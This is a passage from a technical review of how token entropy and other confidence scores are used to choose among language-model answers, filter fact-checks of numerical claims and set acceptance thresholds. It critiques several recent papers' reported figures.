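|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 63 | 70 | 73 |
| 5 | 67 | 60 | 63 | 69 |
| 10 | 68 | 56 | 62 | 72 |

If low entropy indicated a right answer, choosing the lowest-entropy response from ten candidates should work better than choosing from three. The decline suggests that some of this model's most confident responses are wrong. *REWIND* similarly found that wrong responses have lower entropy than right ones on questions a model usually fails. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so even the 12-point deficit with ten responses amounts to three or four problems, averaged over three runs.

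The last column is the score that Gwak and colleagues propose. They split each response into steps at the blank lines, average the token entropy within each step and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1. They then count the jumps, which are changes between neighbouring steps that differ from the mean change by more than three standard deviations, and choose the response with the fewest. This did at least as well as the average response in all 12 combinations and about 4 points better overall. The pattern of entropy over a response may therefore be more useful than its level. But a response with more steps has more opportunities for a jump, so the count may partly favour short responses. The main comparison also doesn't include majority voting.

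### Weighting the votes

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the weighted vote on nine open models, using questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They compared four confidence scores, none of them entropy. The closest to entropy is response probability, the geometric mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities, which equals 1 divided by perplexity. The other three come from asking the model to judge its own response. They are a verdict of 0 or 1, a rating from 0 to 100, and the probability the model assigns to a verdict of 1.

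| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right response ranked above wrong one | Majority responses needed to match 10 weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| Probability of the verdict 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 | 1.1% |

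The third column compares only responses to the same question, and it ranks the four scores in the same order as the voting results. Ranking the scores by calibration gives a different order. The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, because a score can be well calibrated without separating correct from incorrect responses to the same question.

Response probability saves about 31% of the samples, which is the same improvement as a relative gain of 0.8% in accuracy. The accuracy of a majority vote rises slowly after the first few samples, so it takes several extra responses to match even a small gain. The best score saves 46%. It requires the probability of only one further token, not the probabilities of the response itself, and adds a prompt of about 20 tokens per response.

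The weights need tuning. With raw scores as weights, the saving fell from 31% to 24% for response probability and from 46% to 32% for the best score. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned the temperature for each model and score on a tenth of the questions, so the method requires some questions with known answers.

### Dropping the least confident responses

Weighting votes by raw confidence scores has little effect because the scores differ so little between responses. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a right response to a question about the price of 16 glasses has a self-certainty of 17.81 and a wrong one has 17.13. The right response would therefore count for only 4% more than the wrong one, which would matter only if the vote were almost tied.

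Filtering is a much stronger intervention than weighting, since it gives rejected responses zero weight. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Deep Think with Confidence*, using a method they call DeepConf. Its score is the negative average log-probability of the most probable tokens at each step, which is self-certainty restricted to those tokens. They scored the whole response, its final 2,048 tokens, and its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 23 combinations of model and question set, with 512 responses per question. A plain majority vote reached 83.0%.

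| Part of the response scored | Weighted vote, all responses | Weighted vote, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Least confident 2,048 tokens | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 84.5 |

Weighting alone gained almost nothing. Keeping only the most confident tenth of responses gained about one point, but it made results worse when the score came from the start of the response. This agrees with the earlier finding that confidence at the start of a response does not predict whether that attempt will succeed.

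The averages combine large gains and large losses. On problems from HMMT, a university-run competition, filtering by the whole-response score raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%. When Fu and colleagues filtered by the least confident stretch, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 combinations and fell in 8. They attribute the losses to questions on which the most confident responses agree on a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of the responses avoids most of this risk but hardly improves accuracy.

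The best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote. The set has 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem.

DeepConf can also save computation. The model first writes 16 complete responses, whose confidence sets a threshold. It then abandons any later response as soon as the average confidence of the latest 2,048 tokens falls below that threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight. On the competition problems, the stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than generating 512 complete responses, and its accuracy was between 1 point lower and 8 points higher.

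Much of that saving depends little on token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, 512 complete responses per problem took about 200 million tokens in total. Abandoning low-confidence responses cut this to 140 million, and stopping at 95% agreement cut it further to 66 million. A plain majority vote could stop early in much the same way.

### Do the scores measure reasoning or fluency?

A confidence score might favour right responses because their steps follow from one another, or only because they read more smoothly. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tried to separate the two. Three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini) each wrote ten responses to every question in five sets, two of maths problems and three of multiple-choice questions. Entropy, log-probability and self-certainty each picked one response. The researchers then recomputed the scores in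 ways that should remove information about the reasoning:

- They hid the earlier sentences while scoring each sentence, and in a harsher version hid the question too.
- They put the sentences in random order.
- They took the probabilities from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow most of the arguments.

The candidate answers stay the same, so accuracy changes only if a different response gets the best score. Kim and Kim report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average and conclude that the scores mostly reflect fluency and familiar phrasing.

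The paper's tables don't clearly support this, because its reported results are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, the main table shows accuracy falling 19.2 points with the small scorer, from 52.0% to 32.8%, but the accompanying text gives the drop as 3.86 points. The appendix shows accuracy falling from 57.6% to 56.6% for entropy and from 61.1% to 58.6% for self-certainty.

The appendix is easier to believe. The main tables put Llama 3.1 8B at 30% on GSM8K, while the appendix has it at 89%, and Kang and colleagues measured 82% for a single response from the same model. Averages over the 15 combinations of model and question set in the appendix come out as follows:

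| Change in scoring | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Small scorer | −1.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Shuffled sentences | −1.5 points | −1.3 points |

These losses are generally small, though larger than the paper's summary suggests, and some individual results show large drops. With the small scorer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under self-certainty fell from 85.7% to 75.2% on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. The effect of hiding earlier sentences is unclear. The main table shows an average loss of 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B, the text reports a gain of 0.75, and the appendix has no separate figures for this effect.

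Even a tiny loss would be weak evidence that the scores measure fluency, because a disruption can only remove an advantage that selection already had. Qwen3-8B gets about 96% of GSM8K right, so on most questions nearly any response will be correct. On harder problems, Gwak and colleagues found that the lowest-entropy response from the same model was no better than an average one. If a score selects almost at random, scrambling its inputs will not make its selections worse. A fair test would report how much better each score does than random selection before and after the disruption, on questions with both right and wrong responses.

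The same problem affects another of their results. On MATH-500, scoring only an early part of each Qwen3-8B response selected answers about as well as scoring the whole response, and when the score was entropy, the early part worked better. This seems to conflict with the finding that early tokens don't separate right from wrong responses, but Qwen3-8B answers about 96% of MATH-500 correctly, so there are few wrong responses to separate from right ones.

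Kim and Kim also propose a score meant to isolate the reasoning. It takes the ordinary score and subtracts half of the score computed with the question and earlier sentences hidden. They report a gain of 0.39 points over self-certainty in the text, but in their table the new score is slightly worse on all five sets of questions. Their suspicion about fluency remains plausible, since words contribute most of a response's entropy and digits almost none, but these experiments don't settle it.

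### Early tokens set the sample size, late tokens weight the votes

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues designed a method around their finding that early tokens reflect the difficulty of a question, while late ones reveal more about a single attempt. Their score is the logit gap, not entropy. The method has two stages:

1. Generate responses one after another and average the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each. Stop when 32 responses have reached a threshold, or after 256 responses in total.
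2. Rank all the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest-ranked response gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on. Return the answer with the most votes.

Harder questions tend to get more responses, because fewer of their early scores reach the threshold. The researchers used a separate competition to set each model's threshold, which ranges from 10 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19 for Qwen3-8B.

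They tested the method on the five models and three question sets described earlier by replaying stored responses in random order. Accuracy is in percent, and compute is relative to generating 256 responses per question.

| Number of responses | Majority vote | Vote weighted by late confidence | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78.27 | not given | 0.125 |
| Set by early confidence | 78.44 | 79.54 | 0.176 |
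| 256 | 78.71 | 79.71 | 1 |

The full method reaches 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and uses 17.6% as many tokens. The first stage accounts for the entire reduction in tokens but slightly lowers accuracy. The second stage raises accuracy by about 1.1 points without generating more tokens.

A plain majority vote over 32 responses, shown in the first row of the table, uses even fewer tokens and scores only 0.44 points lower than one over 256. Choosing the number of responses by early confidence scores 0.17 points higher than the 32-response vote but uses about 40% more tokens. The median number of responses was exactly 32 for all five models, so on a typical question all of the first 32 responses reached the threshold. Most of the saving is therefore possible because a majority vote needed far fewer than 256 responses. A weighted vote over a fixed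 32 responses would show whether the first stage is worth having, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the model. The full method raised accuracy over a majority vote of 256 responses by 2.1 points for Qwen3-32B, 1.7 for Gemma 4-E4B and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B. It made no difference for GPT-OSS-20B and lowered accuracy by half a point for Gemma 4-26B, the most accurate of the five models. These averages come from only 258 questions, so a one-point difference could easily change on another set.

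The same responses allow a direct comparison of the three rules, with self-certainty as the score. The most confident of 256 responses was right 73.85% of the time, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote and 79.63% for a Borda vote. On AIME 2025, the most confident response was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the majority vote.

In measurements by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, entropy over the first 1,000 tokens ranks questions by difficulty almost as well as the logit gap does, so it could probably replace the logit gap in the first stage of their method. Entropy is weaker at comparing attempts at the same question, even over the last tokens, so it would probably add less to the vote. They don't test a version of the method that uses entropy.

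## Can entropy help check numerical claims?

When a language model writes a number itself, for instance in a summary of a company's accounts, the entropy of the digits reflects the model's uncertainty about the value. When it judges a number in someone else's claim, such as "7 × 61 is 437", it writes only a verdict, "True" or "False". As with the medical exam questions, low entropy then shows only that the model is confident in its verdict, whichever one it is.

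Software can also run the claim through a model and read the probabilities at each digit, as if the model had written the claim. Surprisal suits this use better than entropy because only surprisal depends on the digit in the claim.

### Confidence in a verdict as a reason to search

Many fact-checking systems search for evidence on every claim, which costs money and can bring in irrelevant material. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that searches only when the model's uncertainty seems high. The system computes two scores for each claim.

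The first score is certainty. The model reads the claim and replies with only "True" or "False". The software adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean true ($p_T$) and of all tokens that mean false ($p_F$), then takes the difference:

$$\tau = |p_T - p_F|$$

If the two probabilities add up to 1, the entropy of the verdict falls as certainty rises, so both measures rank claims from most to least confident in the same order. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a certainty of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.098 nats, while 0.6 and 0.4 give a certainty of 0.2 and an entropy of 0.673 nats. Results for certainty are therefore good evidence of how entropy would perform in the same role.

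Adding up the probabilities of the tokens for each verdict avoids mistaking a difference in spelling for uncertainty. A model split evenly between "True" and "true" has a token entropy of 0.693 nats, although both tokens give the same verdict. However, the method sets certainty to 1 if the two most probable tokens give the same verdict, which can hide real uncertainty. If "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the total probabilities of the two verdicts differ by only 0.36, but the claim gets the maximum certainty.

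The second score, consistency, tests whether the model's reasoning changes with its assumptions. The model writes $K$ explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and $K$ on the assumption that it is false. A separate small model estimates the probability $c_{ij}$ that explanation $i$ from the first group contradicts explanation $j$ from the second. Consistency is 1 minus the average:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} c_{ij}$$

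One example is the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a model has learned the correct answer, its explanations will mention Canberra under both assumptions, so they will agree and consistency will be high.

Vague explanations can score just as well, because the formula penalizes only contradictions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an uncertain model generates two explanations: under one assumption, that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and under the other, that Canberra is the capital. These statements are compatible, so the formula should give them a high score, although Wang and colleagues present them as less consistent.

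Two thresholds, which Wang and colleagues chose by looking at the distributions of the scores, then determine what the system does:

| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer without searching |
| High | Low | Search for evidence on the point where the explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Ask the model what information it lacks, then search for that |
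| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

The main risk is in the first row. If a model has learned an outdated population figure, it may give its verdict with high confidence and cite the same figure in every explanation. The system would then skip the search that could correct the figure.

### How much the verdict's probabilities add

Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the models' own stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three sets of claims. The combined score is a harmonic mean of certainty and consistency. Averaging their results over the 15 combinations of model and claim set gives these expected calibration errors, where lower is better:

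| Score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.339 |
| Certainty | 0.321 |
| Consistency | 0.231 |
| Certainty and consistency combined | 0.230 |

The combined score beat stated confidence in all 15 cases, but consistency accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Certainty alone beat stated confidence in only 8 cases. In Wang and colleagues' table, consistency alone has a lower error than the combined score in 9 of the 15 cases, although they write that the combined score has the lowest error in nearly all settings.

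This is discouraging for a filter but doesn't rule one out, because a filter depends on ranking rather than calibration. The combined score ranked verdicts better than stated confidence did, except for GPT-4o on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

The complete system also checked facts more accurately than FIRE, an earlier system that uses stated confidence to decide when to search. The table gives F1 scores with GPT-4o.

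| Claims | Verdict | FIRE | Certainty and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | True | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SciFact | False | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM (claims written by models) | True | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| FELM | False | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVER (claims that need several sources) | True | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| HoVER | False | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The SciFact and HoVER samples have fewer than 200 claims each, so gains of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance, though the gains on HoVER are more convincing. Part of the improvement could come from better searching, since the new system has search methods that FIRE lacks. But when Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same search module, the new confidence score still did better than stated confidence.

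None of these sets consists specifically of numerical claims, so the gains may not carry over to them.

### Numerical claims and a trained verifier

QuanTemp, the main collection for testing fact-checkers on numbers, has 15,514 claims from fact-checking organizations and 423,320 snippets of evidence. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026) gives a typical example. A politician says that local property taxes pay for 80% of Newark's school budget, while the evidence puts the share at 10.3%. The same passages contain 86.3%, the state's share, so a model that looks only for a similar number could wrongly confirm the claim.

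Smink (2026) reports in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* that about 58% of the claims are labelled false, 23% conflicting and 19% true. "Conflicting" means that the evidence partly supports and partly contradicts the claim, whereas entropy measures the model's uncertainty about which label is correct. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to "Conflicting" has an entropy near zero, while one that splits its probability evenly between "True" and "False" has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

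In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, called a verifier, to choose among several responses to the same claim. They had a language model write several responses to each training claim, then trained the 3-billion-parameter verifier to predict whether a response reached the fact-checkers' verdict. For a new claim, the language model writes ten responses, and the system returns the verdict of the response with the highest verifier score.

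The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, in percent. Always answering "False" would score about 24.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote of ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Highest verifier score of ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Ten responses for complex claims only | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

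The fourth method uses the model's internal activations to judge whether a claim is complex, and writes only one response if it is not. It was 1.8 times as fast as writing ten responses for every claim. The paper's headline gain of 18.8% is relative. It matches the rise from 44.8 to 53.2, which was achieved without this shortcut.

Majority voting, the most dependable simple rule on maths problems, helped little with one model and hurt with the other. One of Chungkham and colleagues' examples shows how it can fail. It uses the true claim that the 1956 Republican platform supported equal pay, a minimum wage and several other policies. Nine of ten responses gave the verdict "Conflicting", partly because one piece of evidence quoted the 1928 platform. The answer-level entropy of the ten verdicts is 0.325 nats, so a filter with a limit of 0.5 would accept the wrong verdict. The verifier picked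 the one correct response.

Some of the verifier's advantage may come from learning that most claims are false. With GPT-4o mini, choosing the highest-scoring response raised the F1 score for false claims from 63 to 75 but lowered it for true claims from 41 to 26. With Llama, however, the F1 scores for all three verdicts rose, so a preference for "False" can't explain the whole gain.

The quality of the evidence also matters, because agreement between responses is a reasonable guide when the evidence is clear but a poor one when it is noisy. Smink ran a similar test with 12 responses per claim from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using F1 scores weighted by how common each verdict is. With evidence from a search, a majority vote scored 35.4 and a trained verifier 55.5. The vote did worse than always answering "False", which scores 41.4. When the model instead received the fact-checkers'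 own explanations, the vote beat the verifier by 75.0 to 72.1.

### The CheckThat! 2026 task

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking. Its second task uses claims in English, Spanish and Arabic. For each training claim, entrants receive evidence and 20 reasoning traces that GPT-4o mini generated at different temperatures. They build a system that ranks the traces by how likely they are to lead to the right verdict, then gives a verdict based on the top-ranked ones.

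The organizers score the verdicts by macro-F1 and the ranking by Recall@5, the share of a claim's correct traces that appear in the top five. Recall@5 can be misleadingly low. If all 20 traces reach the right verdict, the top five can include only a quarter of them, so even a perfect ranking scores 25%.

Sinha and Shrestha (2026) describe one entry in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*. They compared a fine-tuned verifier with 7 billion parameters with a much simpler model, which counts words and short strings of characters. The simple model also checks whether the numbers, years and months in the claim appear in the evidence and the trace. These are their results in English, in percent:

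| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall@5 | F1, true | F1, conflicting | F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned verifier | 58.98 | 24.77 | 72.42 | 12.74 | 88.77 |
| Word counts and matching numbers | 58.78 | 22.21 | 70.44 | 18.02 | 87.88 |

The verifier's lead in macro-F1 is only 0.2 points, and both models did badly on conflicting claims. Sinha and Shrestha describe the verifier's input as the claim and the trace's verdict. If the input contains nothing else, the verifier gives the same score to all traces for a claim that reach the same verdict, so it ranks verdicts rather than reasoning. The competition results are not comparable with those of Chungkham and colleagues because the competition used new test claims.

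A model trained on Arabic text reached a macro-F1 of 84.85 on Arabic claims. That test set was much easier because it contained no conflicting claims.

Neither Chungkham and colleagues nor Sinha and Shrestha tested token entropy as a ranking score or compared it with a trained verifier on the same traces. The competition's description doesn't mention token probabilities, so an entrant might have to estimate them with a separate open model.

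Results on maths problems suggest that entropy would do poorly at this ranking. All the traces for a claim answer the same question, and entropy was close to chance at separating right from wrong responses to one question. It was better at recognizing hard questions, so it might help decide how many traces a claim needs. Prakash tested a rule that stops generating traces once a trained verifier's scores clearly favour one verdict. Compared with always generating 15 traces, this reduced running time and cost by 42% to 44% with similar accuracy. Whether entropy could replace the verifier is an open question.

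### The right number for the wrong year

Smink studied what the thesis calls scoping errors, in which a model attaches a number to the wrong year, unit, population, condition or source, even if it copied the number correctly. The DeepSeek model wrote reasoning traces for claims from QuanTemp and for questions about companies' financial reports from FinQA. A human annotator looked for errors in 79 of the traces.

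| | Fact-checking (QuanTemp) | Question answering (FinQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces examined | 38 | 41 |
| With a scoping error | 17 (44.7%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Scoping errors judged to contribute to a wrong answer | 6 of 17 (35.3%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| With an arithmetic error | 2 (5.3%) | 10 (24.4%) |

With so few traces, the true rate of scoping errors could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60% in fact-checking and from 16% to 42% in question answering. The errors are also hard to identify. A second annotator labelled about half of the traces, and chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. They resolved their disagreements afterwards.

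In fact-checking, scoping errors were almost as common in traces with the right verdict (8 of 19) as in those with the wrong one (9 of 19). A model can reach the right verdict by rejecting a false claim for a bad reason. In question answering, where the answer depends directly on the numbers, scoping errors appeared in 10 of 15 wrong traces but only 1 of 26 right ones.

Such errors can probably have low entropy. The thesis doesn't report token entropy, so this is an inference from how the errors arise. Smink's examples suggest three ways it could happen.

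In the first example, a table gives a company's balance as $1,171 million at the end of 2014 and $1,701 million at the end of 2013. The model writes that the 2014 balance is $1,701 million. If it has settled on the wrong column, it can copy each digit with a probability near 1. Entropy would reveal the error only if the model split its probability between the two columns. An even split would give 0.693 nats at the digit where the numbers first differ.

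In other errors, the digits are correct but the words around them are wrong. For example, a passage states that bills sponsored by Democrats made up 16% of all bills passed by the House, but the model writes that only 16% of the Democratic bills were substantive. No score based on the digits alone can detect this error, because 16 is the right number to copy. A filter would have to include the words that identify what the 16% refers to, but entropy also rises there when the same claim can be worded in several ways.

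A calculation can also introduce a scoping error. To check a claim about police shootings between April 2020 and April 2021, the model added the full-year total for 2020 (1,021) to a full-year estimate for 2021 (1,168). The sum, 2,189, is correct, but it covers two years instead of one. Once the model has chosen those two figures, its uncertainty about their sum is likely to be low.

Repeated sampling could expose the first kind of error if the model reads different columns on different runs, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. Smink measured answer-level entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. For QuanTemp claims with evidence from a search, entropy fell from 0.47 to 0.39 after removing traces that an automatic detector had flagged for scoping errors. This doesn't show that the errors caused the disagreement, because removing traces for any reason can lower entropy. With eight unfiltered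 traces instead of twelve, it was 0.44.

### Checking what a number refers to

Smink's detector looks for these errors directly, without using entropy. It finds every number in a trace and determines whether the model copied, calculated or recalled it. A second language model then checks each number according to its origin. For a copied number, it finds the original sentence and compares the unit, date and population. For a calculated one, it checks whether the inputs belong together. The detector flags a trace if a number that matters to the answer fails its check.

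On the full test sets, it flagged 35% of the fact-checking traces and 29% of the question-answering traces. It agreed moderately with the human labels, with weighted F1 scores of 58% and 65%. It identified more than 99% of the numbers correctly, but was right about whether a number was properly used only 77% to 78% of the time.

These mistakes limit its value as a filter. Removing flagged traces before a majority vote changed the results by −1.0 to +1.4 points, depending on the model and the evidence. The best result on FinQA came from a small model trained to predict both scoping errors and wrong answers. Using it to choose among 20 responses gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for a verifier trained only to predict wrong answers and 68.5% for a majority vote.

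## How is the threshold set, and does it carry over to new data?

No single entropy threshold in nats suits every model, and many models are so overconfident that low entropy doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy. Setting a threshold therefore requires measuring how accurate the model's answers are at each level of entropy, on questions like those the filter will be used on.

### Choosing a threshold from marked answers

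The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions from the intended use, have the model answer them with the same prompt and settings as in the finished system, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Compute the entropy score of each answer.
3. Sort the answers by entropy and plot the accuracy of the accepted answers against coverage for every possible threshold.
4. Choose the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the target.
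5. Fix that threshold and test it on newly marked answers.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 answers, finds that 800 are right, and will tolerate errors in up to 8% of the answers it accepts.

| Threshold (nats) | Accepted | Right among them | Accuracy | Accuracy of the newly added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 400 | 376 | 94% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 600 | 552 | 92% | 88% |
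| 0.40 | 800 | 688 | 86% | 68% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 56% |

A threshold of 0.20 meets the target. The filter accepts 600 answers, of which 552 are right, and rejects 400. The rejected answers include 152 of the 200 errors, but the other 248 (62%) are right. If the company discards the rejected answers instead of rechecking them, it loses 31% of the model's right answers.

The best threshold depends on how many checks it is worth doing to avoid one error. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 accepts 200 more answers, 24 of them wrong, so it saves about 8 checks for each error it lets through. Raising it again to 0.40 also saves 200 checks but lets through 64 more errors, or about 3 checks saved per error. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.20 is therefore the best when avoiding an error is worth between 3 and 8 checks, assuming that a check always finds the right answer. The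 last column matters more for this decision than the overall accuracy, because the many correct answers at low entropy can keep overall accuracy high even when answers near the threshold are often wrong.

### How certain is the 92%?

The 92% is an estimate from 600 accepted answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 94%. If the company had marked only 100 answers and accepted 60, the interval would run from about 82% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 2,800 accepted answers, which at 60% coverage means marking about 4,700. High targets also take many answers to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 99% would take 299 accepted answers with no errors.

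These figures assume that the answers are independent. The answers to a hundred questions about one badly scanned table may all be wrong for the same reason, and then they provide much less information than answers to a hundred unrelated questions.

The interval also applies only if the threshold was fixed beforehand. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that just meets the target will tend to pick one that performs better on that sample than it would on new data. The fifth step removes this bias, as long as nobody adjusts the threshold after seeing the result and then reuses the same test.

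Harder questions can also make a threshold fail, even if the AUROC stays the same. In the example, the filter accepts 69% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. If those rates hold but only 600 of 1,000 new answers are right, it accepts 414 right and 96 wrong answers, and accuracy among accepted answers falls from 92% to 81%. In practice, the acceptance rates would probably change too, because harder questions tend to raise entropy.

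### A threshold from a handful of right answers

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) propose using an entropy threshold to decide when a model can stop reasoning. The threshold is the mean entropy of right answers. They say 5 to 10 examples are enough to estimate it, which would avoid the slow work of marking hundreds of answers. The model works on a question in up to four steps of at most 8,192 tokens each. After the first step, software computes the mean token entropy. If it is at or below the threshold, the model stops and returns its answer. Otherwise it continues.

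The reported savings in tests on three models are 25% to 50%, with no loss of accuracy. The table shows six of the nine combinations, in percent.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after four steps | Accuracy of the group stopped early | Reported token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2024 | 86 | 93.3 | 100 | 36.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 71 | 79.3 | 95 | 40 |
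| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 36.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA-Diamond | 62 | 65.2 | 94 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 | 70 | 73.3 | 100 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPQA-Diamond | 57 | 70.7 | 92 | 50.5 |

The savings are probably overstated. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and 36.7% is 11 of 30, so the figure looks like the share of questions that stopped early. A question that stops after one step of four still uses about a quarter of its tokens. If the steps are equally long, stopping 11 of 30 questions saves 27.5%, and the reported range of 25% to 50% becomes roughly 20% to 38%.

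The accuracy of the stopped group is also doubtful. Sharma and Chopra describe it as the share of these questions that the model gets right after all four steps, but a user of the method would get the answer from the first step. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond that used only the first step, answers below the threshold were right about 80% of the time, compared with 94% in the table. The samples are also small. If 11 out of 11 answers are right, the true rate could be as low as 72%.

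Five examples are very few for estimating the threshold. If the entropies of right answers follow a bell curve, the mean of five will usually fall somewhere between their 19th and 81st percentiles, so one user's filter could accept a fifth of the right answers and another's could accept four fifths. With ten examples, the range is still the 27th to the 73rd percentile. The rule also doesn't use wrong answers, so users can't set the threshold to meet a target error rate.

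Sharma and Chopra found no threshold that works for every model and set of questions. On AIME 2024, their threshold is 0.17 nats for Qwen3-30B, 0.32 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.50 for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen's wrong answers averaged 0.31 nats, so applying the GPT-OSS-120B threshold to Qwen would accept about half of them.

The threshold also depends on how many token probabilities are visible, because truncating the list lowers the measured entropy. For GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, using the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5 raised the average entropy of right answers from 0.47 to 0.61 nats and that of wrong answers from 0.53 to 0.69. Right answers measured with 20 tokens had higher average entropy than wrong answers measured with 5, although the gap between right and wrong answers within each setting hardly changed.

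### Does the signal exist only in reasoning models?

Sharma and Chopra also claim that entropy separates right from wrong answers only in models with advanced post-training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their evidence comes from testing Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, on GPQA-Diamond, where entropy averaged 0.168 nats for right answers and 0.177 for wrong ones. That gap is 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 for the other three models on the same questions. If entropy is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 for Llama and 0.70 to 0.72 for the others.

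This result comes from one model on one set of questions. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.5 standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.64, so a signal could still exist. Llama also differs from the other models in its developer, age and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The Qwen model on the "reasoning" side is itself instruction-tuned, though its training may well have included reinforcement learning.

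*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) is a useful check because it measures several entropy scores on instruction-tuned models. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model Sharma and Chopra tested. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems in maths and physics.

| Questions | Mean token entropy | Maximum token entropy | Summed token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
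| GSM8K | 0.732 | 0.752 | 0.788 |
| MATH | 0.556 | 0.840 | 0.886 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.526 | 0.747 | 0.856 |

Mean entropy is nearly useless for this Llama model on the two harder sets but works moderately well on GSM8K. The other two scores work on all three sets, so the signal is present, and averaging over the response hides it. Mean entropy also did poorly for Qwen3-8B on MATH, with an AUROC of only 0.570, compared with 0.876 for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

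As in the earlier tests of summed entropy, length probably explains part of this success. The test cut responses off at 2,048 tokens. A response that hits this limit has a large sum and often counts as wrong because it has no final answer.

### Predicting the accuracy of a whole domain

*Entropy Sentinel*, published in January 2026, mainly aims to detect when a model is doing badly on a new kind of question without marking any answers to it. The method computes eleven statistics of the token entropies in each response: the mean, maximum, sum, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and five percentiles. A small classifier, trained on marked answers from other domains, uses these statistics to estimate the probability that the response is right. The estimated accuracy for a domain is the average of these probabilities, so three responses with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give an estimate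 of 70%.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of maths and science questions. They trained classifiers on every combination of one to four sets and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. The table shows results for five models with a classifier trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. A rank correlation of 1 means the classifier ranked the other eight sets correctly by accuracy.

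| Model | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation |
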